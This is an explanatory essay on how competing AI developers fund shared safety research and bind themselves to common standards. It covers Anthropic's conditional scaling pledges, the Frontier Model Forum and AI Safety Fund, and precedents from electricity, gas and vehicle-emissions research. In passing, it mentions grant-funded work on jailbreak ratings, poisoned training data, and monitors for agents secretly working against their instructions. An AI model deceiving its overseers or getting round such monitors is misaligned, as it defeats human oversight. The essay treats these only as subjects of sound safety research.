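# Pooled safety research funding and binding shared standards among competing AI developers

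## Why competitors underfund safety, and what can bind them

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Three of them, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, compete for the same customers, staff and investors. They also need answers to the same safety questions, such as how to tell whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon, how to train a model that won't deceive the people running it, and how to stop thieves from copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). An answer found at one company would usually work just as well at the others.

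Two kinds of arrangement are meant to make use of that. In a pooled fund, several competing firms pay for research whose results they can all use, as with the AI Safety Fund, which a few of these companies set up in 2023. A shared standard is a written requirement that several firms apply to their own conduct and that somebody can check each of them against. Nuclear operators, chemical makers, stockbrokers, electric utilities, farmers and the horse-racing business have already tried one or the other, and have had to deal with firms that wouldn't pay, comply or join.

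The difficulty starts with the kind of thing safety research is. Economists call something a public good when one user's share leaves no less for anybody else, and when the supplier can't keep others from using it. A published method for testing models has both properties. (Not all safety work does. A firm can keep a finding to itself, and customers will pay for a model that reliably follows instructions, so some of the work earns its own keep. The trouble lies with the rest.)

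A safety failure at one AI company can also harm the others. In its October 2026 prospectus for its stock listing, Anthropic told investors that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI could trigger broad reputational damage" to the industry, as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A company that helps a rival avoid an accident therefore protects itself, but it also protects every competitor that did nothing.

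### Four developers and a fund

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose four developers can each spend 1 unit of money on safety research, and each unit spent is worth 0.4 to every developer, including the one that pays. Each unit then produces 1.6 of value, so the group as a whole gains from funding the research. But a developer that pays alone gets back only 0.4 and ends up 0.6 worse off. If all four pay, each receives 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 and ends up 0.6 ahead after subtracting its own payment.

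If one of them stops paying while the other three continue, it receives 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 and spends nothing, so it gains twice what it made by taking part.

| Developers paying | Each payer ends up with | Each non-payer ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | – |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

A developer does 0.6 better by keeping its money, whatever the others do, so the fund collapses even though all four prefer the top row of the table to the bottom one. A firm that benefits from common research or restraint without contributing its share is a free rider. The developers who pay still benefit from the fund if there is one free rider, but if there are two, the remaining two are worse off than if nobody had paid.

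A penalty can fix this. If a defector has probability *p* of getting caught and paying a penalty *F*, it expects to lose *p* × *F*, so defection is unprofitable only when *p* × *F* is greater than 0.6. If detection is certain, the penalty must exceed 0.6. If the chance of detection is one in two, the penalty must exceed 1.2, and if it is one in ten, the penalty must exceed 6, which is six times the contribution the firm was trying to avoid. Contributions to a fund are easy to monitor because the treasurer knows who has paid. Outsiders have a much harder time seeing whether a company ran a safety test honestly before releasing a model. A pooled fund can therefore rely on modest penalties, but a shared standard needs either good inspectors or very large penalties.

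Repeating the choice every year also helps. If the other three respond to a defection by ending the fund for good, the defector gains 0.6 this year and forgoes 0.6 every year after. Staying in is then better for any firm that gives next year's gains at least half the weight of this year's. An ordinary business should be that patient, but a company whose managers believe the next two years will settle who wins may not be.

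The agreement's penalties don't apply to non-members, which are firms in the same industry that have not joined it. Suppose a fifth developer never joined but can use the published research as well as anyone. It gains 1.6, while each of the four members nets 0.6. If it joined and paid, its own gain would fall to 1.0 and each original member's would rise by 0.4, so it has no reason to join even though the members would benefit. A member free to resign is in much the same position, so a penalty for cheating does little unless the member also loses something by leaving. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic included the non-member problem in its risk factors for investors, warning that the wider industry may not adopt similar safety measures.

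Restraint is harder to secure from competitors than research funding. In the example, research funded by one developer alone still leaves each of the other three 0.4 better off. But a developer that alone holds back a dangerous model may achieve nothing if a rival releases an equally dangerous one a month later, and the developer that held back will have lost customers and some of its influence over what happens next.

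### A pledge that depends on what rivals do

Anthropic has worked through this reasoning in its own rules. Since September 2023 it has published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks from its models. The original version, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, obliged the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever its scaling outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures, with no condition about what other companies did.

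Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from a more demanding list of measures that it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic writes of these measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." An appendix sets out promises for particular situations involving "highly capable" models. The working test for such a model is whether it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

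If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead." If instead all the competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay until it does. If a single competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay.

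The appendix contains no promise to delay if a rival is level with Anthropic and careless, which is the case where the four-developer arithmetic applies most strongly. The policy does require disclosure and a higher level of sign-off. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because others would create the danger anyway, it must analyse the competition in a published risk report, and both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body inside the company's governance structure) must approve that report.

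Anthropic's main reason for revising its safety pledge is what it calls a collective action problem. If one developer stopped to put safeguards in place while others pressed on, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company concedes that this has not happened yet. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeated the remark. Anthropic had also hoped its example would help turn such policies into industry standards or law, but it now says this worked only in part, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

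A less obvious reason for the change was that the old rules gave the company an incentive not to find that a model had crossed a capability threshold, since that finding could trigger very costly safeguards or even a halt. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists this among the justifications. It seems a good one, because a rule that a firm enforces against itself, using evidence it gathers itself, gets weaker as obeying it becomes more expensive.

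Critics saw a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had abandoned commitments including one "not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous", and treated the change as a question of trust. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, had already responded to this kind of criticism in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had said it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. He also granted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was irrevocably binding itself, and that the company was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post replied that Anthropic could have said directly that its commitment depended on other developers if it had meant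 that, and called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive".

Both sides have a point. A rule is binding when someone other than the firm can impose a consequence for breaking it. The old pledge was never binding, since Anthropic could withdraw it, and the new one isn't either. Anthropic judges for itself whether it has a significant lead, and its own board approves changes to the policy. Outside reviewers may publish criticism, and a third party checks each year whether the company followed its procedures, but neither can stop a model. The critics did lose an expectation that Anthropic would hold back, which matters because a rival deciding whether to hold back has to guess whether Anthropic will.

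In principle, a conditional pledge is also a better tool than an unconditional one. A developer that pledges to pay if the others do owes nothing if they refuse. But the fund holds together only as long as all four developers make the pledge and can check on each other. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, effective July 8, 2026, kept an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

### When a firm holds back alone

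Developers sometimes restrain themselves unilaterally, although the simple arithmetic implies that none would. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. On November 30 he disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It did so to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and no incident had forced the decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

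*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Eli Lifland, 2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which estimates that holding back the training run delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, since research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei was measuring the delay against the company's lead, while Lifland was measuring it against the date at which the danger arrives. If both are roughly right, a firm can give up a good deal of its lead by holding back and still delay the danger very little.

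The other weakness is that the delay is hard to check from outside. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile post on a personal blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date. Nobody outside will see the day training begins either, so *p* in the example is close to zero. The post does give one reason to believe the delay was real. Anthropic had already disclosed it in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That penalty comes from securities law and is unrelated to AI safety.

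In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that restraint can benefit a company through a "race to the top". He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies take an interest in the practice. If such gains in hiring and reputation were worth more than 0.6, a company would benefit from contributing alone and the problem would disappear. But Amodei gives no figures, and he concedes that the method works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this means running two races at once, one towards better safety practice and one towards superintelligence, and that the safety standard Anthropic is aiming for is still far too low. Amodei does not rely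 on example alone, and holds that only law can secure wide compliance, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

### Three questions and six means

Any arrangement between competitors can be judged by who pays for it, what happens to a firm that breaks the rules, and whether it reaches non-members. Anthropic pays for its own policy, a breach would cause it some embarrassment, and the policy doesn't apply to any other company. An arrangement can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. For example, a generously funded research pool may have no rules, and a strict code may cover only the firms that needed it least.

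Six means of binding turn up again and again.

- **Contract and expulsion:** firms sign an agreement with set penalties, and the group throws out a member that breaks it, which hurts only if membership was worth having.
- **Peer pressure:** executives see how their own firm scores against the others, and the laggards answer for it to people whose opinion they care about.
- **Insurance:** an insurer charges a careless firm more or refuses to cover it, so that a firm which can't operate without cover has to behave.
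- **Compulsory membership:** the law bars a firm from doing business unless it belongs to a self-regulatory organisation, a private body, usually paid for by the industry, that writes rules for its firms and enforces them.
- **Statute:** legislators impose the duty themselves, and the state punishes a breach.
- **Extension of rules:** a public authority takes an agreement among some firms and makes it binding on every firm in the sector.

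*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate." An insurer that can't pay for the worst case has no reason to price it properly. Lawsuits face a similar difficulty, and Amodei wants liability alongside regulation, rather than either alone.

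Contracts and peer pressure don't change the fifth firm's position, and it still collects its 1.6. The same is true of insurance, unless a law makes cover compulsory. Compulsory membership, statute and extension of rules can all bind that firm, but each needs a public authority. People who favour voluntary policies have often acknowledged this. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, written by one such advocate, says that voluntary adoption is no substitute for regulation. Anthropic takes the same view in the policy that loosened its pledge. It says its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best through "governance of all relevant frontier AI developers by third parties", with independent standards bodies and auditors doing what they can voluntarily in the shorter run.

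## The AI Safety Fund and the Frontier Model Forum

In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit association for frontier developers. It develops good practices for managing severe risks, mainly from biological and other weapons and large cyberattacks. It also supports research and passes warnings between members. The AI Safety Fund followed that October. Both are voluntary and have stayed small.

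Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they, like the founders, had to show that they were developing or deploying frontier models and had a record of building safety measures into them. Two years later, Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, named the same six members in testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Companies outside the Forum include xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

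### Conditions of entry

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must first prove that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so a company some way behind the leader can still qualify.

Under the safety conditions in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, an applicant must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and must publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must have a review process that could delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside research, take part in the Forum's work, and promise funding for at least three years.

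These conditions apply to companies seeking to join. They set no penalty for a member that later guts its review process or ignores its own guidelines, and no procedure for expelling one. Any decision to punish a member would presumably fall to the Forum's operating board, where each of the six companies has one seat. Board members hold jobs such as head of global affairs or head of national security policy at the companies they would be judging.

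Members' fees pay for the Forum. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, or an average of $500,000 per member in 2025. Between 55 and 61 per cent of each year's spending went on programmes, and most of the rest on administration.

Members get guidance for that money. By the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects ranging from measuring the computing power used in training to outside assessment of models. One brief, from May 2025, describes an emerging consensus on how much biological skill a model can have before its developer should test it further or strengthen its safeguards. The Forum does not penalize a company that rejects this threshold, or one that accepts it but fails to follow it.

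The Frontier Model Forum's most recent product is closer to a shared standard. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a common way to rate how dangerous a jailbreak is, meaning a repeatable trick for getting past a model's safeguards. Assessors score the capability that the jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works, and how easy it is to use and to discover. The Forum is taking public comments until December 21, 2026, and plans to test whether different assessors arrive at similar ratings. Consistency matters because nobody can hold a company to a measure if the company and its critics get different results from it. The framework only rates jailbreaks, so each developer still decides which ones to fix and how fast. Any duty to fix them would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

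### Warnings between rivals

In March 2025 all six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement. It covers flaws in models (such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data), attempts to steal or tamper with models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as skill in making weapons. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists nine permitted uses for the information members receive, all tied to safety and security. Members may use it to strengthen their defences or design better tests, but not to improve their products.

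The Forum can keep private warnings from outsiders, which it cannot do with published research. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes an arrangement in which only members could take part. Economists call this kind of benefit a club good. It gives a company some reason to join and stay, and losing access is the closest thing to a penalty that the Forum has.

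Keeping a warning from a non-member leaves that developer's model, and the public, exposed. In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Frontier Model Forum said it intended to try voluntary sharing with other frontier developers. That would probably make models safer, but it would also give non-members the main benefit they now miss by not joining.

It is hard to tell how much the members share. The Forum reports that they have exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this has led to concrete improvements, but it gives no counts or examples that an outsider could check. The agreement also permits sharing without requiring it, so a company that discovers an embarrassing flaw can keep quiet and still read what the others share, and they would have no way of knowing. The Forum warns that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if companies fear that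 it will bring penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage.

The best-documented use of the channel protects the members' business as well as the public. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (Bloomberg Government, April 2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers in breach of the owner's terms. Meserole told Congress that this is a safety problem because the copy picks up the original's abilities without its safeguards. That's a fair point, but each of the three also stands to lose customers to a cheap copy, so their cooperation here is weak evidence that they'd share something that only hurt them. Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on what US antitrust law allows companies to tell each other,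 and singled out distillation as a subject where it would help.

### What the fund has paid for

The founders announced the AI Safety Fund with "over $10 million", and the Forum's annual report now gives the total as $12 million. The money came from the four founding companies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the technology investor Jaan Tallinn. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* names these backers but doesn't give the amount that each contributed. That omission is frustrating because charitable foundations, unlike the companies, have no competitors they could leave to pay. The fund is a modest success at getting competitors to pay for a public good if the companies supplied $11 million, but it is mostly philanthropy if they supplied $2 million.

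The fund has made two rounds of grants.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Began April 2024 | Awarded November 2025 |
| Total | $4 million | Over $5.2 million |
| Recipients | 12 | 11 |
| Average grant | About $333,000 | About $473,000 |
| Route in | By invitation | Open calls, over 100 proposals |
| Subjects | Biosafety tests, dangerous capabilities, deceptive behaviour | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents, synthetic content |

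One early product was the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio built to test whether a model can help someone troubleshoot a failed virus experiment. It has 322 questions, with original micrographs and photographs, and is available to safety teams, regulators and academics. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models assist with bacterial weapons. At the end of 2025 it was withholding them pending a review of whether publication would be dangerous. Because of such risks, research of this kind can't always become a full public good, even with generous funding.

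The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a second round of grants that went further in studying the behaviour of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Apollo Research is building monitors that use only what can be seen from outside the model to catch an agent secretly working against its instructions. Morgan State University is comparing how people perform in cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. A University of Toronto project studies how sanctions keep order in groups of AI agents.

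The AI Safety Fund issued its call for cybersecurity research, *RFP* (2024), in November 2024, a year before it awarded these grants. In June 2025, the Meridian Institute, an outside body that had run the fund from the start, announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund's management.

The two rounds add up to about $9.2 million, which leaves at most $2.8 million of the $12 million, less whatever it has cost to run the fund. The Forum plans to spend the remainder on narrowly defined projects that address urgent obstacles in safety and security research. (Meserole's figure for research funding allocated so far is higher, at more than $10 million. The Forum also makes some grants directly, which may explain the difference.)

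The AI Safety Fund has raised $12 million from all its backers. If the four founders had provided all of it in equal shares, each would have paid $3 million, or $1 million a year over the three years to October 2026. OpenAI has since promised £5.6 million to a British research fund. At $1.35 to the pound, that is about $7.6 million, which is more than two and a half times the most it would have paid under an equal split and 63 per cent of the AI Safety Fund's total. The AI Safety Fund's size therefore probably has little to do with what its founders could afford.

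### A larger pool with a government in it

OpenAI's money went to the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs to support research on making AI systems act as their developers intend. According to the institute, the project started in July 2025 with over £15 million. A further £12 million early in 2026 brought the total to £27 million, or about $36 million at the same exchange rate, three times the size of the AI Safety Fund. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists OpenAI's contribution separately, and it works out to about a fifth of the total, but the announcement groups Microsoft's support with that of "others".

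The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. They averaged £450,000 and were capped at £1 million each. Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project* reported that a second round would open in summer 2026.

Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Canadian and British public bodies, and several philanthropies had backed the project from the beginning.

| Forum member | Named backer of the AI Safety Fund | Named backer of the Alignment Project |
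|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes (£5.6 million) |
| Google | Yes | No |
| Amazon | No | Yes |
| Meta | No | No |

Meta's fees help pay for the Forum and any grants the Forum makes directly, so Meta isn't quite a free rider. It may also spend heavily on its own safety research. But even among six companies that have all promised to support outside research, only three appear on both lists.

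Because the British fund includes public money, it can survive the departure of a single company. But taxpayers then pay part of a cost that the developers would otherwise have to split. In *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, Quinn questions whether safety investment can keep pace with the industry's rapid growth, even with backing from large technology companies.

### Who picks the questions

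Companies that pay for research into their own products have an interest in the results. They can influence those results without falsifying anything, by choosing topics whose answers they would find acceptable. Researchers who hope for another grant may learn to avoid other topics.

The AI Safety Fund's rules gave its backers some room to do this. The fund chose the topics, and in the first round it also invited the applicants. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the fund supported only research on models already in deployment. The reason may be innocent, since outside researchers rarely have access to any others. But developers first encounter new dangers in models they haven't released, and the rule excluded research on those. None of the 11 projects in the second round examines whether developers follow their own safety policies,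 although a technical research fund might well have left that out anyway.

Outside administrators and expert review are the usual safeguards against funder influence, and the fund's original design included some of both. Meridian ran the fund independently, and the founders promised an advisory committee of independent experts, people from AI companies, and experienced grant-makers. Meridian is now gone, and the fund is managed by the Frontier Model Forum, an association whose board consists of employees of AI companies, four of which paid into the fund. The Forum calls the second round's review "rigorous" but doesn't name the reviewers.

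The fund has paid for work that could embarrass its backers, including tests for deception and for whether models help with dangerous virology. This is some evidence against bias, but it is weaker than it might be because developers need such tests themselves and a bad result tends to hurt all of them at once. A better check would be to compare the 11 winning proposals with the 90 or more that lost, to see whether potentially embarrassing ones did worse. Without that comparison, the only evidence on bias is the fund's structure, which suggests it, and a handful of grants that suggest otherwise.

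The companies are further removed from choosing the research in the Alignment Project, because a public body runs it and makes the awards. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, told Computer Weekly that the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". A fund can protect that independence through how it raises money. The Health Effects Institute, for example, takes money from both the US government and the carmakers whose exhaust fumes it studies.

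## Joint research institutes in electricity, gas and vehicle emissions

American electric utilities budgeted $270 million (roughly $900 million in today's money) for their joint Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) in 1982 alone, compared with $12 million for the AI Safety Fund since 2023. The utilities had set up EPRI a decade earlier, when the Senate was considering a tax.

### Dues in place of a tax

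In November 1965 a blackout left 30 million people in the north-eastern United States without electricity. The Electric Power Research Institute's own history, on the trade site Energy Central, traces the institute (EPRI) to the political scrutiny of the following years and to the engineer Chauncey Starr, who presented his plan for it to a Senate committee. According to a briefing written for its advisory council (EPRI, 1981), the industry offered EPRI as an alternative to a Senate proposal to tax electricity and spend the money on a federally managed research programme. EPRI opened in 1973.

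EPRI's 650 sponsors in 1981 owned about 70 per cent of the country's generating capacity. The owners of the other 30 per cent paid nothing, whereas a tax would have reached every utility. If those owners had contributed at the same rate, the 1982 budget would have been about $386 million. The industry had in effect given up some money to keep control of the research.

The threat of a tax can't fully explain why so many utilities paid, since each would have preferred that the others contribute enough to keep Congress away. Price regulation probably mattered more. Most American utilities in the 1970s had a monopoly in their own territory, and a public commission set their prices to cover their costs. If the commission accepted research dues as a legitimate cost, the utility could pass them on to its customers without being undercut by a competitor.

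In return, EPRI gave the commissioners seven of the 25 seats on its advisory council to represent customers, although the council could only advise. About 450 industry representatives sat on the committees that reviewed the programme in detail. EPRI Journal (1978) described this committee structure as giving sponsors "direct access and strict accountability."

EPRI hired outside organisations to do its research, partly so that the results would reach companies able to turn them into products. It sent technical information mainly to its members, but the public could get it on request. A utility that paid nothing could therefore learn a good deal from the research, though it had no say in choosing the projects.

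For problems that affected only some plants, EPRI managed separately financed owners' groups, which worked on steam generator corrosion, pipe cracking and nuclear safety analysis. Free riding is harder in such a group because it is small and everyone knows who has the problem. AI developers could fund some safety research in the same way, such as work on a flaw that two or three of them share. Research that helps everybody a little would still need a general fund.

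### A charge on pipeline gas

The gas industry had a steadier source of money. Most interstate pipeline companies belonged to the Gas Research Institute (GRI), a non-profit organisation. From 1978 these companies added a small charge to the gas they carried and passed the proceeds to GRI. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate pipelines, approved the charge and reviewed GRI's programme and budget every year. FERC let the companies recover research costs only if the work would ultimately benefit their customers.

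No law required pipeline companies to join the Gas Research Institute (GRI), whereas American farmers in many sectors must pay research and marketing levies. But membership cost the companies almost nothing, because they could pass the full cost on to their customers.

The Gas Research Institute (GRI) originally charged dues at a flat rate per unit of gas. Oil & Gas Journal's *GRI proposes new R&D surcharge tied to market*, from the early 1990s, gives the rate as 1.51 cents per thousand cubic feet and the programme's size as $200 million, which implies about 13.2 trillion cubic feet of gas a year. A household that burned 100,000 cubic feet would have contributed $1.51. Pipelines already metered their gas, so the formula needed no new inspectors and left little room for argument over dues.

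Several pipelines then asked FERC to let them leave. They said competition was forcing them to bear the charge themselves, though gas consumers were meant to pay it. Suppose a customer can get its gas carried by another route for 50 cents per thousand cubic feet. A pipeline that wants to keep this customer can charge at most 50 cents in total, so if it owes 1.51 cents of that to GRI, it keeps 48.49. The charge still appears on the bill, but it comes out of the pipeline's revenue.

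GRI responded with a plan to tie the surcharge to conditions in the gas market, and in 1997 FERC proposed something firmer. A permanent surcharge would pay for GRI's core programmes, meaning the research that benefited gas consumers in general. Opposition forced a negotiated settlement instead, which FERC approved the following year. Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC OKs new GRI funding agreement* (1998) sets out the decline in industry funding:

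| Year | Industry funding for GRI | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | $164 million | Core and other projects |
| 1999 | $132 million | Core and other projects |
| 2000 | $98 million | Core and other projects |
| 2001 | Up to $70 million | Core projects only |
| 2002 to 2004 | Up to $60 million a year | Core projects only |

The order of the cuts makes sense because companies can be asked to pay for projects that mainly help them, while research that helps every gas consumer has no obvious buyer. The settlement therefore kept the surcharge longest for the work that most needed it, though even that work lost its guaranteed funding after seven years.

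The settlement also let pipelines discount the surcharge to keep customers who might otherwise leave. Some East Coast gas distributors objected that discounts in some regions but not others would discriminate against their customers. Their objection had merit, because when discounts go to buyers who can go elsewhere, those with no alternative pay the most, and they don't necessarily gain the most from the research.

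Pipelines, gas producers, consumers and many local distributors supported the deal. FERC maintained that technologies developed with GRI's money had cut the cost of gas for "all classes of consumers." FERC was not a neutral judge, since it had approved those programmes year after year. But if this claim was even roughly right, the surcharge was phased out even though it had funded successful research.

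As the surcharge shrank, companies shipping gas gained a way to contribute voluntarily. According to a FERC notice, the Columbia pipeline agreed to put a "check-the-box" option for this on its invoices from January 1999. This moved the free-rider problem from the pipelines to their customers.

*GTI debates* (Lorenzetti, 2004) reported that GRI's successor, the Gas Technology Institute, had asked FERC to extend its guaranteed funding from the surcharge for five more years. The American Gas Association and the US Department of Transportation supported the request. When FERC took up the application, it quoted its earlier statement that all funding of GRI would be voluntary after December 31, 2004. The request suggests that the institute was not confident that voluntary contributions would replace the surcharge.

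### When customers can leave

The four-developer example shows why competition is so hard on voluntary dues. There, a contribution of 1 unit brings the firm that pays it a benefit of 0.4. Let *r* be the share of the contribution that the firm recovers by charging its customers more. Its net gain from contributing is then

0.4 − (1 − *r*) = *r* − 0.6.

A monopoly whose regulator lets it recover everything has *r* = 1 and comes out 0.4 ahead, so it will pay even if nobody else does. If it can recover only half, it ends up 0.1 behind and would rather stop. The research is worth exactly as much as before. (The arithmetic flatters the monopoly a little, because its regulator may also make it hand some of the savings from research to its customers.)

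This suggests that contributions can hold steady for years while competition grows, then fall quickly once *r* drops below 0.6. In practice, firms would reach that point at different times. The pipelines that asked to leave GRI first were presumably those whose customers had the most choice.

Electric utilities came under similar pressure in the 1990s, when some states began to let customers choose their supplier. A utility that paid EPRI's dues then had to compete with suppliers that didn't. EPRI survived, and EnergyTech's *Electric Power Research Institute* reports that its members account for about 90 per cent of electric utility revenue and that it has partners at more than 450 companies in 45 countries. But competition can reduce common research even when membership stays wide, because a firm can remain a member while paying less or directing its money towards projects that mainly help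 itself.

Frontier AI developers are in a weaker position than regulated utilities to fund shared safety research, because no regulator sets their prices to cover it and customers who dislike a price rise can switch to another model. A charge on every developer's sales would avoid this problem, since none could undercut the others by refusing to pay. The Gas Research Institute's surcharge came close to such a charge while customers had few other ways to get gas.

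### Two paymasters with opposite interests

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), founded in 1980, studies how air pollution, particularly vehicle exhaust, affects people's health. By 2000 it got half its money from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and half from 28 makers and sellers of vehicles and engines. EPA writes the emission rules and the manufacturers must meet them, so each side has reason to distrust research funded only by the other.

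HEI, rather than either side, picks the studies. According to HigherGov, a database of federal awards, HEI consults its sponsors on a five-year plan and then invites proposals, which outside scientists assess. A research committee chooses among them, and an independent board of directors gives final approval. When a study is finished, a separate review committee, which took no part in choosing it, examines it and publishes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses alongside the results. HEI makes the results freely available as far as it can.

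The arrangement had its hardest test in the late 1990s, over two studies of fine particles, which are bits of soot and other matter less than 2.5 micrometres across that people breathe deep into their lungs. *An association between air pollution and mortality in six U.S. cities* (Dockery et al., 1993), a study led from Harvard, followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other risks, it found a death rate 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 47 per cent). The second study used American Cancer Society data on 552,138 adults in 154 cities and found a difference of 17 per cent between the most and least polluted.

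In 1997 EPA relied partly on these results to set a new national limit for fine particles. Critics in industry and Congress attacked the methods, and some demanded that the researchers release the data. Others replied that the participants had joined on a promise of confidentiality. Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked HEI to arrange an independent reanalysis, according to the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000). (In a grant summary, EPA instead attributes the request to itself, Congress and industry. Both accounts may be true, since every party had something to gain from a referee.)

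HEI put several groups between its funders and the findings. Its board appointed an expert panel under Arthur Upton, a former director of the National Cancer Institute. The panel held a competition to choose the analysts, which was won by a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. An advisory board of scientists and interested parties helped frame the questions early on. A special panel drawn from HEI's review committee then scrutinised the finished work, and HEI printed comments from the original researchers in the same volume. Krewski's team had access to the confidential data, but the public did not.

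The team first checked a sample of the original records and repeated the original calculations. It found some mistakes, such as missing periods of observation in the Six Cities data that contained 14 deaths, but correcting them made no material difference. (It couldn't audit the air-quality data behind the Cancer Society study, so it built a fresh set from historical records and got essentially the same results.)

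| Study | Original ratio of death rates | Ratio in the reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Six Cities | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| American Cancer Society | 1.17 | 1.18 |

A ratio of 1.26 means a death rate 26 per cent higher at the more polluted end of the range.

The team then tested whether the association held in dozens of alternative models and added factors that the published analyses had left out, including exercise, lung function and marital status. The association survived, but it weakened when the analysts accounted for the tendency of neighbouring cities to have similar pollution and death rates, and when they included sulphur dioxide, which had its own association with mortality. In the Six Cities data it dropped substantially, though it stayed statistically significant, when the model accounted for the general fall in particle levels during the study. Krewski's team concluded that more than one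 pollutant might be responsible. HEI's reviewers agreed, and added that no single study of this kind can prove a cause.

An institute that took half its money from vehicle companies confirmed the main evidence for a rule that industry had fought. This is evidence that such research can go against its funders, although it was an easier test of independence than it looks. The other half of the money came from EPA, whose rule was at stake and which had as much to gain from a confirmation as industry had from a refutation. Vehicle companies also shared the blame for fine particles with power stations and factories, and coal-burning power stations were a much larger source of American sulphur dioxide than cars were.

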